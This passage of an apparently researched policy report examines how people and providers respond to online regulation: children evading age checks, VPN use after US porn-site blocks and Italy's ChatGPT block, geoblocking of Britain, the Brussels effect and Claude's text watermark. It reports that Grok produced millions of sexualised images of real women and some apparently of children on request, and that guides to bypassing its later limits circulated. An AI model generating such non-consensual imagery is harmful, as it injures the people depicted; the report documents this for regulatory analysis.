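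Most children who get past an age check use simpler methods than a VPN. In BMG's survey, 39% had got past at least one, often by giving a false date of birth. The survey also found that 53% had chosen a website, app or game to avoid a check, including 37% who picked one because it had no check at all. The most common goal was to play online games, and many gaming platforms are not required to run adult age checks, so these figures don't necessarily show mass displacement to rule-breaking sites. About a fifth of the children who chose a platform without checks, or roughly 8% of all children surveyed, were looking for adult content.

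Ofcom also measured children's use directly instead of relying on their own reports, using monitoring software to record 28 days of device use by each of 701 children aged 8 to 14. In that time 8% opened a pornography site, and half of those children reached at least one site without age checks. Most visits lasted less than ten seconds, which suggests that children were moving from site to site looking for one that would let them in. Of the children who opened pornography sites, 62% came straight from a search engine at least once. In May 2026 a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites with neither age checks nor a block on British visitors.

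### Disguise or switching: the American evidence

Since 2023, 25 American states have passed laws that require pornography sites to verify age. Pornhub blocked all users, including adults, in nearly all of those states, while its two largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, continued to operate without checks. Both owners are foreign, Pornhub's Canadian and its rivals' Czech, but they responded differently. Compliance across the wider market appears low. Researchers at Georgia Tech detected checks on fewer than 15% of self-described adult sites in Georgia and Texas, although their software could have missed some checks, such as those behind a login.

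*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) uses Google search data to estimate the effects of state age-verification laws. It compares each state that has a law with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without one whose combined searches had followed the same path before the law. The estimated effect is the gap that opened afterwards. Three months after the law, searches for the main compliant site were down 51%, searches for its main non-compliant rival were up 48.1%, and searches for VPN services were up 23.6%.

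These percentages can't be added or ranked, because each is measured from a different starting level. People who search for a VPN also may not install one. And Google judges location by internet address, so people who do turn on a VPN aren't counted in their own state's figures.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided the problem of VPNs hiding users' locations by using browsing records for 2022 to 2024 from the measurement company Comscore. Comscore pays or rewards about 550,000 American internet users for installing tracking software. It knows each user's home area from registration, so a Texan who visits Pornhub through a server in Canada is still recorded as a Texan.

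The economists compared devices in states where Pornhub closed with devices in states where it stayed open, before and after each closure. They then broke down the 4.68 minutes a week that the average device had spent on the 25 largest adult sites.

| What happened to the time | Minutes a week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never restricted access | 2.29 | 49% |
| It stayed on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | 30% |
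| It moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones | 0.49 | 10% |
| It left adult sites altogether | 0.49 | 10% |

People who lost access to a site kept almost three times as many minutes by disguising their location as by switching sites. But the largest group had to do neither, because their usual site ignored the law. Searches for the main non-compliant site rose by nearly half, while the 0.49 minutes that moved to non-compliant sites increased the time spent there by about a fifth. The economists saw no meaningful movement to obscure sites outside the top 25, and the effects held steady for the eight weeks they measured.

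Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time people still spent on blocked sites. Some of that time could come from people reading Pornhub's notice about the closure, or from adults who passed an age check on another site. The economists think both are minor. Their panel contains only adults, so results for minors remain a guess. Desktop computers make up 87% of the devices, and the software records nothing in private browsing mode. Adults aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but households with children cut back more than households without.

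In the blocked states, Pornhub's own count of local visits by internet address would have dropped almost to zero, but the study found that the time people there spent on the site fell by only 54%. Pornhub's 77% figure for Britain therefore probably overstates the fall in actual use, though nobody can say by how much.

If Pornhub's revenue followed viewing time, it would lose 54% of that revenue to blocking (q = 0.54 in the cost condition). For the invented service with a banned product, obeying became the better choice at a loss of 85%, so a block that VPN users can get through would not have been enough to make obeying worthwhile.

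British users probably switch sites more and use VPNs less than these proportions suggest. The ten most popular sites in Britain all check users' ages, whereas Americans spent half their viewing time on sites that ignored the law, so Britons had more to gain from looking for a new site. British adults could also get into Pornhub by proving their age until 2 February 2026, when it stopped accepting new British registrations, while most Americans in the blocked states did not have that option.

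### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. The service returned in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Because the block was sudden and affected only one country, economists could compare Italians with their neighbours.

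Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the block, the chance that an Italian developer with a listed employer would release software on a given day fell by about half from roughly 2.4%, then recovered. Broader measures of output showed no significant change, and neither did developers without a listed employer.

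The economists also compared EU countries on daily Google searches for VPNs and the number of people using Tor, a free tool that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several computers. Both rose significantly in Italy. Their explanation was that programmers lost two days finding a way around the block and then went back to work.

In a later version of their paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) expanded the sample to over 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. Experienced developers now showed only a small decline on routine tasks, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers produced more than before, and were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days. This makes the VPN explanation harder to accept, because beginners should have lost output too if everyone had spent two days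 installing VPNs. Kreitmeir and Raschky now suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers had been slowing beginners down, and they call their evidence on VPN use "tentative".

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian block, estimates an immediate 8.7% fall in developers' productivity and explains why VPN use would make such an estimate too low. If losing ChatGPT lowers productivity by d, and a share s of users get round the block and lose nothing, the average fall across all users is only (1 − s) × d. An observed fall of 8.7% would then mean a true fall of 11.6% among those who lost access if a quarter of users evaded the block, and 17.4% if half did. Counts of searches and Tor users don't give s, because they don't show how many people then opened ChatGPT.

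The Italian case therefore shows that demand for VPNs rose when a government blocked a chatbot, but not how much people kept using the chatbot. Programmers also had less reason to use a VPN than Pornhub's visitors did, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, still worked in Italy. They could switch to it without breaking any rule.

A four-week block is also a poor guide to countries where a service has never been available, as with ChatGPT in China, Russia and Iran. The first version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper summarises two earlier studies of China that suggest the difference matters. Hobbs and Roberts found that people turned to circumvention tools when China suddenly blocked Instagram. Chen and Yang gave such tools to randomly chosen Chinese internet users, but access increased their demand for uncensored information only when the researchers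 also encouraged them to use it. People seem more willing to evade a block to keep something they already use than to reach something they have never tried. If so, more people will evade a block on a generation service that was already popular than on one that was never available.

### How governments have responded

British ministers have so far made the services responsible for dealing with circumvention. Providers have to consider it when they assess whether children are likely to use their service. Ofcom told the BBC that platforms may not encourage people to use VPNs to get round the checks. Lord Leong, a government spokesman in the House of Lords, indicated in November 2025 that services doing so could face enforcement action.

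It is less clear what else a provider must do once it has blocked the whole country. A suicide discussion forum blocked British visitors on 1 July 2025, but the charity Samaritans told Ofcom that people in Britain could still reach it that November, and Ofcom investigated. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought VPNs might explain the access. If regulators held providers responsible for every visitor who disguised their location, providers could no longer rely on geoblocking to withdraw from a market.

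Banning VPN apps or setting a minimum age for them would go further. Lord Leong told the Lords that the government was not considering a ban, because many people use VPNs for legitimate reasons. The government then commissioned BMG's survey to inform its policy on circumvention. Ofcom's July 2026 recommendations still dealt with the services that run checks. Ofcom thought search engines, operating systems and app stores might also do more, but it did not include VPN providers.

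The question is likely to return because ministers announced in June 2026 that they would stop social media companies offering their services to under-16s. The rules are due to take effect in spring 2027. Brown and colleagues cite research in which teenagers in Australia, which already restricts social media for minors, report using VPNs to get round the restrictions.

One alternative is to move the check from the website to the device. A phone would record its owner's verified age during setup and pass it to any adult site they opened, with or without a VPN. Brown and colleagues point out that this could reduce evasion by VPN but would not affect sites that ignore the signal. Ofcom is due to report on age checks in app stores by January 2027. Its main tool against users switching to sites without checks is enforcement. By July 2026 it had opened investigations covering 88 adult sites, 73%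 of which had since added checks or blocked access from Britain. It was giving priority to sites that had gained users by ignoring the rule.

One objection to restricting VPNs is that most of their users seem to be adults. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, told the Lords that Ofcom's guidance suggested only one VPN user in ten was a child, and that adults might be turning to VPNs because of legitimate worries about privacy. An age limit would also require VPN companies to check everyone's age, so adults would have to identify themselves to buy a tool many of them want for anonymity.

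Children also use VPNs for ordinary reasons. In BMG Research's survey, the most common reason was keeping their activity private (30% of users), ahead of reaching age-restricted sites (22%), and 81% of users said a VPN made them feel safer. Parents paid for the VPN in 43% of cases, so a ban for minors would often overrule a parent's decision. Banning paid apps might also push teenagers towards free ones, some of which harvest their users' data, although that warning comes from a company that sells paid VPNs. Limits on VPNs also wouldn't affect children who visit sites without age checks.

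## Do mainstream generation services comply, split or withdraw?

Large generation services usually have named owners, paying customers and lawful products, so they risk far more than an anonymous nudify site if they ignore a country's content rules. The best-documented example of how they respond is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and included in his social network X. In late 2025, any X user could tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask for changes, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply.

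### The wave of edits and the limits on them

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in huge numbers to undress women and sometimes children. *Deepfake Regulation Accelerates After Grok Controversy* (Chmura, 2026) gives two estimates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks, over 23,000 of which appeared to depict children. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 1.8 million were probably sexualised images of women. Both estimates work out to at least 200,000 sexualised images a day.

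Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026. On 9 January X limited Grok's image feature to paying users, but TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the limit applied only to public replies to Grok. Free users could still edit pictures on X's desktop site, or by pressing and holding an image in its app. The separate Grok app had not changed.

X announced broader limits on 14 January. According to the German broadcaster DW, X's statement had two parts:

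- The Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users, including subscribers.
- X would geoblock the generation of images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, both through the Grok account and "in Grok in X", wherever such images are illegal.

Some coverage blurred X's limits on editing images with its limits on generating them. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) described the ban on edits as applying only where such images are illegal, while *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* took it to be worldwide, as the wording quoted by DW implies. If the ban was worldwide, X complied everywhere on edits but restricted generation only in some countries. Britain was one of the geoblocked countries. The limits also took time to work. The Washington Times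 (2026) found that free users could still edit images through a button on X on the afternoon of 15 January.

Malaysia and Indonesia had by then become the first countries to block Grok. They eased or reconsidered their blocks after X promised more safeguards and accepted registration requirements, according to Chmura. The two national blocks, an Ofcom investigation and worldwide press coverage all came within about a week, so nobody can say which of them led X to act. National laws can explain the geoblock, but public outrage probably explains why X also stopped the edits in countries where they were legal.

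### Did the limits work?

No one has used the same method to count Grok's sexualised images before and after the limits and published the results. The nearest substitute is a count of requests. ISD found over 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted between the end of December and 11 January. The number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March.

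ISD's search found far fewer posts in five months than the number of images others estimated for two weeks, so it must have missed many requests and is better evidence of the trend than of the scale. The peak had passed before the 14 January limits, so the paywall or fading publicity may explain part of the fall. According to ISD, Grok appeared to have stopped producing what people asked for, but pictures from December were still on X in late March.

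Other findings were less reassuring. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported in June that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, Grok.com. Guides to getting round the limits were circulating publicly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Grok had produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, but did not date the test.

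These findings can all be true, because ISD studied Grok's public replies on X and Wired studied a separate website. X's 14 January statement did not mention Grok.com.

British law also treats Grok on X and the standalone Grok service differently. Ofcom explained in February 2026 that the Online Safety Act covers images that users can share with one another, which includes Grok's posts on X. The Act generally does not cover an image that a chatbot makes in a private conversation without searching the web, unless the image is pornographic, in which case the service must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

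The standalone service would still be outside those duties if xAI moved to London, so the gap does not depend on location. There is no evidence that xAI built a separate app to exploit the gap. Britain's February 2026 offence of making or requesting such images without consent applies to users whichever service they use.

### Where the investigations stand

Governments used their existing laws, and few had finished their work by December 2026. The entries for Malaysia, Indonesia, India, Brazil, Canada and Australia come from Chmura's mid-February review.

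| Authority | Action over Grok | Last known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom (UK) | Opened a case against X on 12 January | Open; no provisional decision |
| Information Commissioner's Office (UK) | Opened a data protection case against X and xAI on 3 February | Under way in February |
| European Commission | Opened proceedings against X on 26 January | Undecided in early December |
| French prosecutors | Opened an investigation | Under way in March |
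| Malaysia and Indonesia | Blocked Grok | Lifted or under review in February |
| India | Warned X that it could lose legal protection for users' posts | X had blocked thousands of items and hundreds of accounts |
| Brazil | Gave xAI 30 days to stop fake sexualised images | Pending in February |
| Canada | Widened a privacy investigation of X | Pending in February |
| Australia | Asked X about its safeguards | Pending in February |

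The EU case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), X may not have properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, and it may not have sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's functions.

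In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found no mention of Grok in X's three annual risk reports, one of which rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok comes in three variants, and that X should have assessed it because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission's decision on this will also matter to other companies, because a platform that can decide which of its products count can leave the riskiest one out of its assessment.

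In Britain, the case concerns X Internet Unlimited Company, the Irish company that provides X there. Ofcom reports in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that, in some circumstances, accounts that had not completed an age check could still see age-restricted pornography. X fixed this immediately, and on 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and complaints handling. It made no finding on the child-safety duties it set aside. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and hear X's reply before it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

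X changed Grok nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, and both cases were still undecided some ten months after they opened. Possible penalties can still matter before a ruling. SpaceX, the Musk company that now carries Grok's legal risks, put those risks at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock market listing, according to Clubic.

### Services that left Britain

Civitai, a site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them, instead blocked access from the whole of the UK. The block began at 12:59 a.m. British time on 25 July 2025, the day the Online Safety Act's child-safety duties took effect.

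A Privacy Guides forum thread, *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, reproduces the notice shown to British visitors. In it, Civitai blamed the Online Safety Act, citing biometric age checks, complex legal risk assessments and personal liability for staff. Civitai had looked into complying but decided that a team of its size could not. It hoped to return but gave no date.

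The notice somewhat overstated the first burden, since Ofcom also accepts methods such as credit card checks. But the Act does require a site like Civitai to assess the risks of illegal content and the risks to children, remove illegal material quickly and run a complaints system. Model-sharing marketplaces like Civitai also face particular legal risk. ISD cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models built to reproduce real people's likenesses, most of them on such marketplaces.

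There is good evidence that the rule caused Civitai's block, because the dates match, the company named the law, and the notice was only for British visitors.

JanitorAI, where users chat with AI characters, also blocked Britain from 24 July 2025. In an announcement quoted by airhangerf15 in *JanitorAI Blocks UK Access Due to UK's Online Safety Act*, the operator admitted that it had "completely botched" understanding the law's requirements and said that they went beyond content moderation. JanitorAI seems to have planned to stay until it understood what compliance would require.

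Nobody has counted how many generation services have withdrawn, and the visible cases probably exaggerate the share, because a service that leaves has to tell its users why they can't use it, while one that adds an age check has little reason to announce it. Official records can also be ambiguous, since a closed case could mean that a service complied or that it left. For example, Ofcom closed its age-check case against Novi, which runs the AI companion service Joi, in July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

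### Who stays and who leaves

Even with its very large audience, ChatGPT has complied with regulators to stay available, and OpenAI changed it in 2023 to get back into Italy. In 2026 the European Commission designated it a Very Large Online Search Engine under the Digital Services Act, after OpenAI declared at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK online safety update* (2026). The designation brings extra duties.

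Size matters partly because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A risk assessment costs about the same whether a site has ten thousand British users or ten million. Age checks add a cost for each user and drive some users away. Let n be the number of users in the country, r the yearly revenue from each, k the share who complete the age check, v the cost of checking each one, and f the fixed cost. A provider that stays and complies earns

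**n(kr − v) − f**

When this is below zero, leaving is better than complying. Suppose, using invented figures, that each user brings in £2 a year, a check costs 20p and the fixed cost is £150,000. The experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests a k of roughly 0.5 for a facial age estimate and 0.25 for an ID check. With a facial age estimate, each user is worth 80p after the check, so the service needs 187,500 British users to break even. With an ID check, each user is worth 30p, and it needs 500,000. Regular customers would probably tolerate a check better than the visitors in that experiment.

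The value of each product matters more than the size of its owner. MediaLab owns the image-sharing site Imgur and the messaging app Kik, neither of which is a generation service. In September 2025 it blocked British visitors from Imgur but kept Kik available with age checks (ISPreview, *Popular image sharing site Imgur.com blocks access to UK visitors*, 2025). MediaLab gave no reason, but it must have judged the two products separately.

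A small safety team doesn't necessarily make a company leave. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while outside estimates put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. Civitai described its small team as an obstacle to complying. xAI stayed in Britain without hiring more people, though it presumably could have. X could also remove the offending feature and keep almost all of its business, whereas Civitai's legal duties arose from the uploads that make up its core product.

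Providers that depend on app stores, card payments and advertising should be more likely to comply or leave, because other companies can cut off their income. In serious cases, British courts can order payment firms and advertisers to drop a service and internet providers to block it. On 2 December 2026, when the EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery took effect, the Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores how they keep such apps out, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. But there is little evidence that this dependence decides which providers leave. Civitai's notice mentioned neither app stores nor payments.

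Providers can also respond differently to the same regulator. In September 2026 Ofcom began a programme on adult and messaging services and contacted 25 that it considered high risk. Reed Smith reports that several are adopting StopNCII, which uses digital fingerprints to detect copies of known intimate images, while several others have blocked British users.

### Is withdrawal a form of arbitrage?

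A provider that geoblocks Britain, as Civitai did, is obeying the Online Safety Act, which places duties on services that people in Britain can use. Withdrawal resembles regulatory arbitrage because the provider arranges its business so that British law stops applying, but the provider also loses its British users. An offshore nudify site that ignores the law keeps its British revenue. Withdrawal can still leave adults in Britain without a lawful product.

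A geoblock is closer to evasion than withdrawal if the service keeps taking money from customers it knows are in Britain and using VPNs. A provider could also blur the distinction by leaving while a regulator is investigating and returning once the case is closed.

Chmura argues that uncoordinated investigations increase the risk of arbitrage because platforms can satisfy the strictest regulators and give the others lower priority. X split its service with a geoblock, which fits that description, but selling a product where it is legal doesn't evade any law. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* makes a stronger objection, that geoblocking controls where an image is made but not where it spreads. A user in a permissive country can make a fake nude of a British woman, and it can be circulating in Britain within minutes.

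That objection applies to rules meant to protect the person in the picture. An age check protects the viewer, so blocking British viewers achieves most of the law's purpose. A block on fake nudes based on the requester's location protects British women only from requests made in Britain. The worldwide ban on edits resolved this objection for Grok's replies on X, but the geoblock on generation did not.

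Ofcom has to treat a service that blocks Britain as no longer in breach, even though its owner could lift the block in minutes. Ofcom (2025) said it keeps such sites on a watchlist. In October 2026 Ofcom told a House of Lords committee that it can ask a court to block a site or cut off its payments only while the breach continues. It suggested changing the law so that it could get an order in advance against services that had geoblocked Britain but could easily return.

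## Do providers apply EU rules worldwide, or keep models out of the EU?

A provider that blocks British visitors, as Civitai did, can still sell to the rest of the world. Leaving the EU costs more, because the bloc has about 450 million consumers. A provider that stays has to meet EU rules there, and it may then sell the same version everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect.

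The Brussels effect is de facto when companies apply an EU rule to customers in countries that never adopted it, and de jure when other governments copy the rule into their own law. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act*, it is essential to distinguish these effects from a law's extraterritorial scope. For example, an American company that marks AI-generated text for its French customers is obeying EU law, but if it also marks text for Americans, that is a de facto Brussels effect.

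### When one version for everyone pays

Bradford's theory has five conditions:

- The market is large enough that companies want to stay in it.
- The authorities have the expertise to write workable rules and the means to enforce them.
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets them is lawful almost everywhere.
- The target is "inelastic", which Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, explains as producers having little ability to divert their business away from the regulated market.
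- The product is "non-divisible", meaning that a separate version for the EU is impossible or costs more than it saves.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the usual example of EU rules spreading beyond the EU, but even it spread only partially. Crum notes that Apple and Google adopted its standards worldwide and that it inspired data protection laws in California and Brazil. In 2018, however, Facebook moved 1.5 billion users out of the GDPR's reach.

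Some arithmetic shows how the last condition works. Let R be a provider's yearly revenue from the EU and C the yearly cost of complying there. Let D be the yearly cost of keeping a separate version for the rest of the world, and W what the provider would lose by giving the EU version to everyone, for instance because some customers dislike it. Compared with leaving the EU, a provider gains R − C − W by selling one version worldwide and R − C − D by splitting the product. It applies the EU rule worldwide when

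**W < D and R > C + W**

Suppose a provider's EU revenue (R) is 100, complying there (C) costs 8, and maintaining a separate EU version (D) costs 5. If applying the EU rules elsewhere (W) costs 2, the provider gains 90 from one worldwide version and 87 from separate versions, so it applies the rules worldwide. If W is 12, one worldwide version gains only 80, so the provider keeps separate versions. Leaving the EU would be more profitable only if compliance consumed nearly all the EU revenue.

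The cost of running a separate EU version and the cost of applying a rule worldwide both vary by rule, even within one product. A provider can switch a label on or off by country with little code, but following a training-data rule only in the EU may require a second model. Companies can therefore apply one EU rule worldwide and limit another to the EU.

### The 2022 prediction

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied the theory to the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act. Writing some months before ChatGPT appeared, they tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the law.

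Siegmann and Anderljung based their main case on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in medical devices or recruitment, which they put at 5% to 15% of the EU market for AI. Many of the companies selling these systems also sell outside Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung expected demand for some of the products to be fairly inelastic, so most buyers would keep buying even if compliance raised the price. Some products would also need "early forking", which means changing a basic feature early in development and then maintaining two sets of software.

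They thought a de facto effect was especially likely for medical devices, some worker management systems, some legal software and some biometric tools. They thought it was less likely for credit scoring and government systems, whose markets tend to be regional. They also thought requirements on record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity were more likely to spread than others.

They thought the effect might reach foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on, because developers may want those products to meet EU requirements by default. They also saw a "modest chance" that companies would label AI-generated content outside the EU, since removing a label could look dishonest.

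They expected mainly countries that trade heavily with the EU to copy its rules (the de jure effect), and thought China was more likely to do so than the United States.

### Reasons for doubt

Crum's article, published in *Internet Policy Review*, is an ex-ante assessment. It judges how likely the effect is from the nature of AI and the text of the Act, because in 2025 there was little experience to measure. Crum finds three ways in which AI differs from the technologies behind earlier Brussels effects:

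- Privacy and defamation were familiar problems with settled law, whereas nobody yet knows the full range of harms from AI.
- Companies need regulation to help the public trust their products, so they don't simply treat it as a burden.
- The market for AI may not end up in the hands of a few giants, as much of the internet economy did.

The point about trust could equally favour a Brussels effect, because companies have a reason to advertise EU compliance everywhere if customers see it as a mark of quality, as Siegmann and Anderljung argued. Uncertainty is the stronger objection because it affects the Act's contents. Crum finds the Act procedural and open-ended, and rules that leave much undecided are hard for foreign governments to copy or for companies to build into products. Crum expects governments, including the EU, to watch one another and borrow what works.

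Politics has also become less favourable. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, though China and every EU country signed. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence*, a November 2025 paper, also argues that the effect is less apparent for AI than it was for online shopping and social media.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, expect the Act to spread but think it is a poor model to copy, because the EU built it on product safety law. In product safety, risk is the likelihood of an event multiplied by its severity. That works for a machine that may crush a hand, but it works badly for harms to rights that build up from many small acts. For example, a recruitment tool that slightly disadvantages one group may do little damage in one decision but a great deal over a million. Private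 bodies also write the technical standards that put the Act's general terms into practice, with little public involvement.

Other countries that adopt this model may also adopt its weak protection for rights. Almada and Radu think this weakness would also become harder to fix by treaty, because the EU was pressing for the Council of Europe's AI convention to follow the same approach.

### How the Act binds companies abroad

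The AI Act covers providers that place AI on the EU market, as well as providers abroad if people in the EU use their systems' output. According to Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act*, legislators added the rule on output partly to stop companies from sending European data to an AI system abroad and bringing back only the result.

The law firm thinks the test could apply far more widely than that. A single AI-generated picture made in India and shared on social media in France could bring its original provider within the Act. The Commission's transparency guidelines exempt "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised" downstream use, but it is unclear how a provider would prove that a use was unauthorised. Other guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of service may not be enough.

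Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) lists ways a developer can place such a model on the EU market, even for free, including through a programming interface, mobile app, cloud service or public repository. A developer in Texas that uploads a model's weights to a public repository as part of its business can therefore become a provider under EU law without a European office or customer.

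Every such provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also test it, guard it against theft and report serious incidents.

A developer can avoid these duties by keeping the model out of the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), if a developer supplies a model to a company abroad and that company builds it into a product sold in the EU, the developer is normally the model's provider. If the developer has explicitly excluded EU use, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead. This gives developers a legal reason to exclude EU use in their terms.

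### A watermark for everyone

Anthropic's decision to watermark text from its Claude models is the clearest recent case of a company applying the AI Act worldwide. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect.

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word. In a sentence about cold weather, "overcast" and "grey" may be equally good, and the software normally chooses between them with a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company replaces this random number with one calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers can't see a difference, but anyone with the key can check a passage for the watermark. The method works poorly on short texts, and a complete rewrite removes the watermark.

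Anthropic adopted the watermark to comply with the Act and applied it globally because it did not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models whose text is now watermarked, including when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings.

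Anthropic's decision looks like a case of non-divisibility (D greater than W). Slaughter and May note that running separate models for separate regions often takes prohibitive computing power, and suggest this may explain the decision better than any wish to export EU law. The decision probably does Anthropic some harm outside Europe, since the announcement angered some users who objected to any interference with the model's choice of words. Anthropic says its own tests found no effect on quality.

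The United Nations University describes worldwide marking as a choice, not a legal obligation. That is mostly right, but the output test makes the distinction less clear. If Anthropic marked text only for European customers, unmarked text from an American customer could still be used in Europe, and Anthropic would have to show that the use was incidental. Marking all text avoids this problem. Borak (2026), in *Anthropic's new watermarking could let AI businesses outsource EU compliance*, points out that worldwide marking may also help companies that build products on Claude meet their own EU duties. Siegmann and Anderljung had suggested the same motive for developers of foundation models.

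Other companies have responded differently. When Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) compared Anthropic and OpenAI in August, OpenAI's marking focused mainly on images and audio. Anthropic has said it will keep evaluating other approaches, so it could confine its text watermark to Europe if it found a cheap way to do that.

Evidence for the de jure effect is similarly mixed. Slaughter and May see similarities to the Act in South Korea's AI law and a Brazilian bill, both of which sort uses of AI into risk tiers. Several American states have passed or proposed rules on labelling AI content. The US federal government, Britain and China have chosen a lighter approach than the EU. Similar wording doesn't prove copying, because governments facing the same problem may reach the same answer independently.

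### Companies that cite the Act

A wider survey may show the Brussels effect in hundreds of companies. The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed more than 100,000 data points on the AI policies of 2,973 companies worldwide. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU.

Only 13% of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53% of those cited the Act.

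| Group | Share of the group above | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies analysed | | 2,973 |
| Have a formal AI governance framework | 13% | 386 |
| Cite the AI Act in it | 53% | 205 |
| Have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

About 96 foreign companies, or 3% of the whole sample, therefore cite the Act. American companies make up 35% of them, and information technology companies nearly 40%. The Foundation calls the effect "not yet broad-based".

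The Act can bind companies based outside the EU, though Hajdari's article describes these foreign companies as having no legal obligation to follow it. An American software company with customers in Germany must obey the Act for those customers, and the industries that cite it most sell across borders. Many of the 96 may therefore be acknowledging a law that binds them. A de facto Brussels effect would require a company to change how it treats customers outside the EU, and a sentence in a governance report doesn't show that.

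Citing a law is also weak evidence of day-to-day practice. Only 12.4% of all companies had a policy requiring a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. The data cover only what companies disclosed at one point in time, so some may have had the same policies before the Act and added a reference to it later. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* treats the data as a reason not to dismiss the Brussels Effect, but notes that some companies had responded to EU digital rules by redesigning only their European services.

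### How often models reach Europe late

A provider that finds compliance too difficult or uncertain can delay a release in Europe or never make it. In June 2026, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Anderljung was head of policy when the 2022 prediction appeared, published a count of such cases, *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the EU and UK with those in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each gap.

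| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

Roughly nine releases in ten therefore reached the EU at the same time as the United States. The best models did so even more often. The only exception was Claude 3 Opus, which European developers could still use through its API from the first day.

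The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases in total. A model missing from both places appears to count twice, since 11% and 7% of 375 add up to about 68. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support, and the other three fall into neither group.

Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially how it applies to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text models. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, and a model's training data may contain personal details about people who never dealt with the company. A filter added after training doesn't change what data the developer used. A separate European version could therefore mean training another model, so D in the formula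 is high and waiting may be the cheapest choice.

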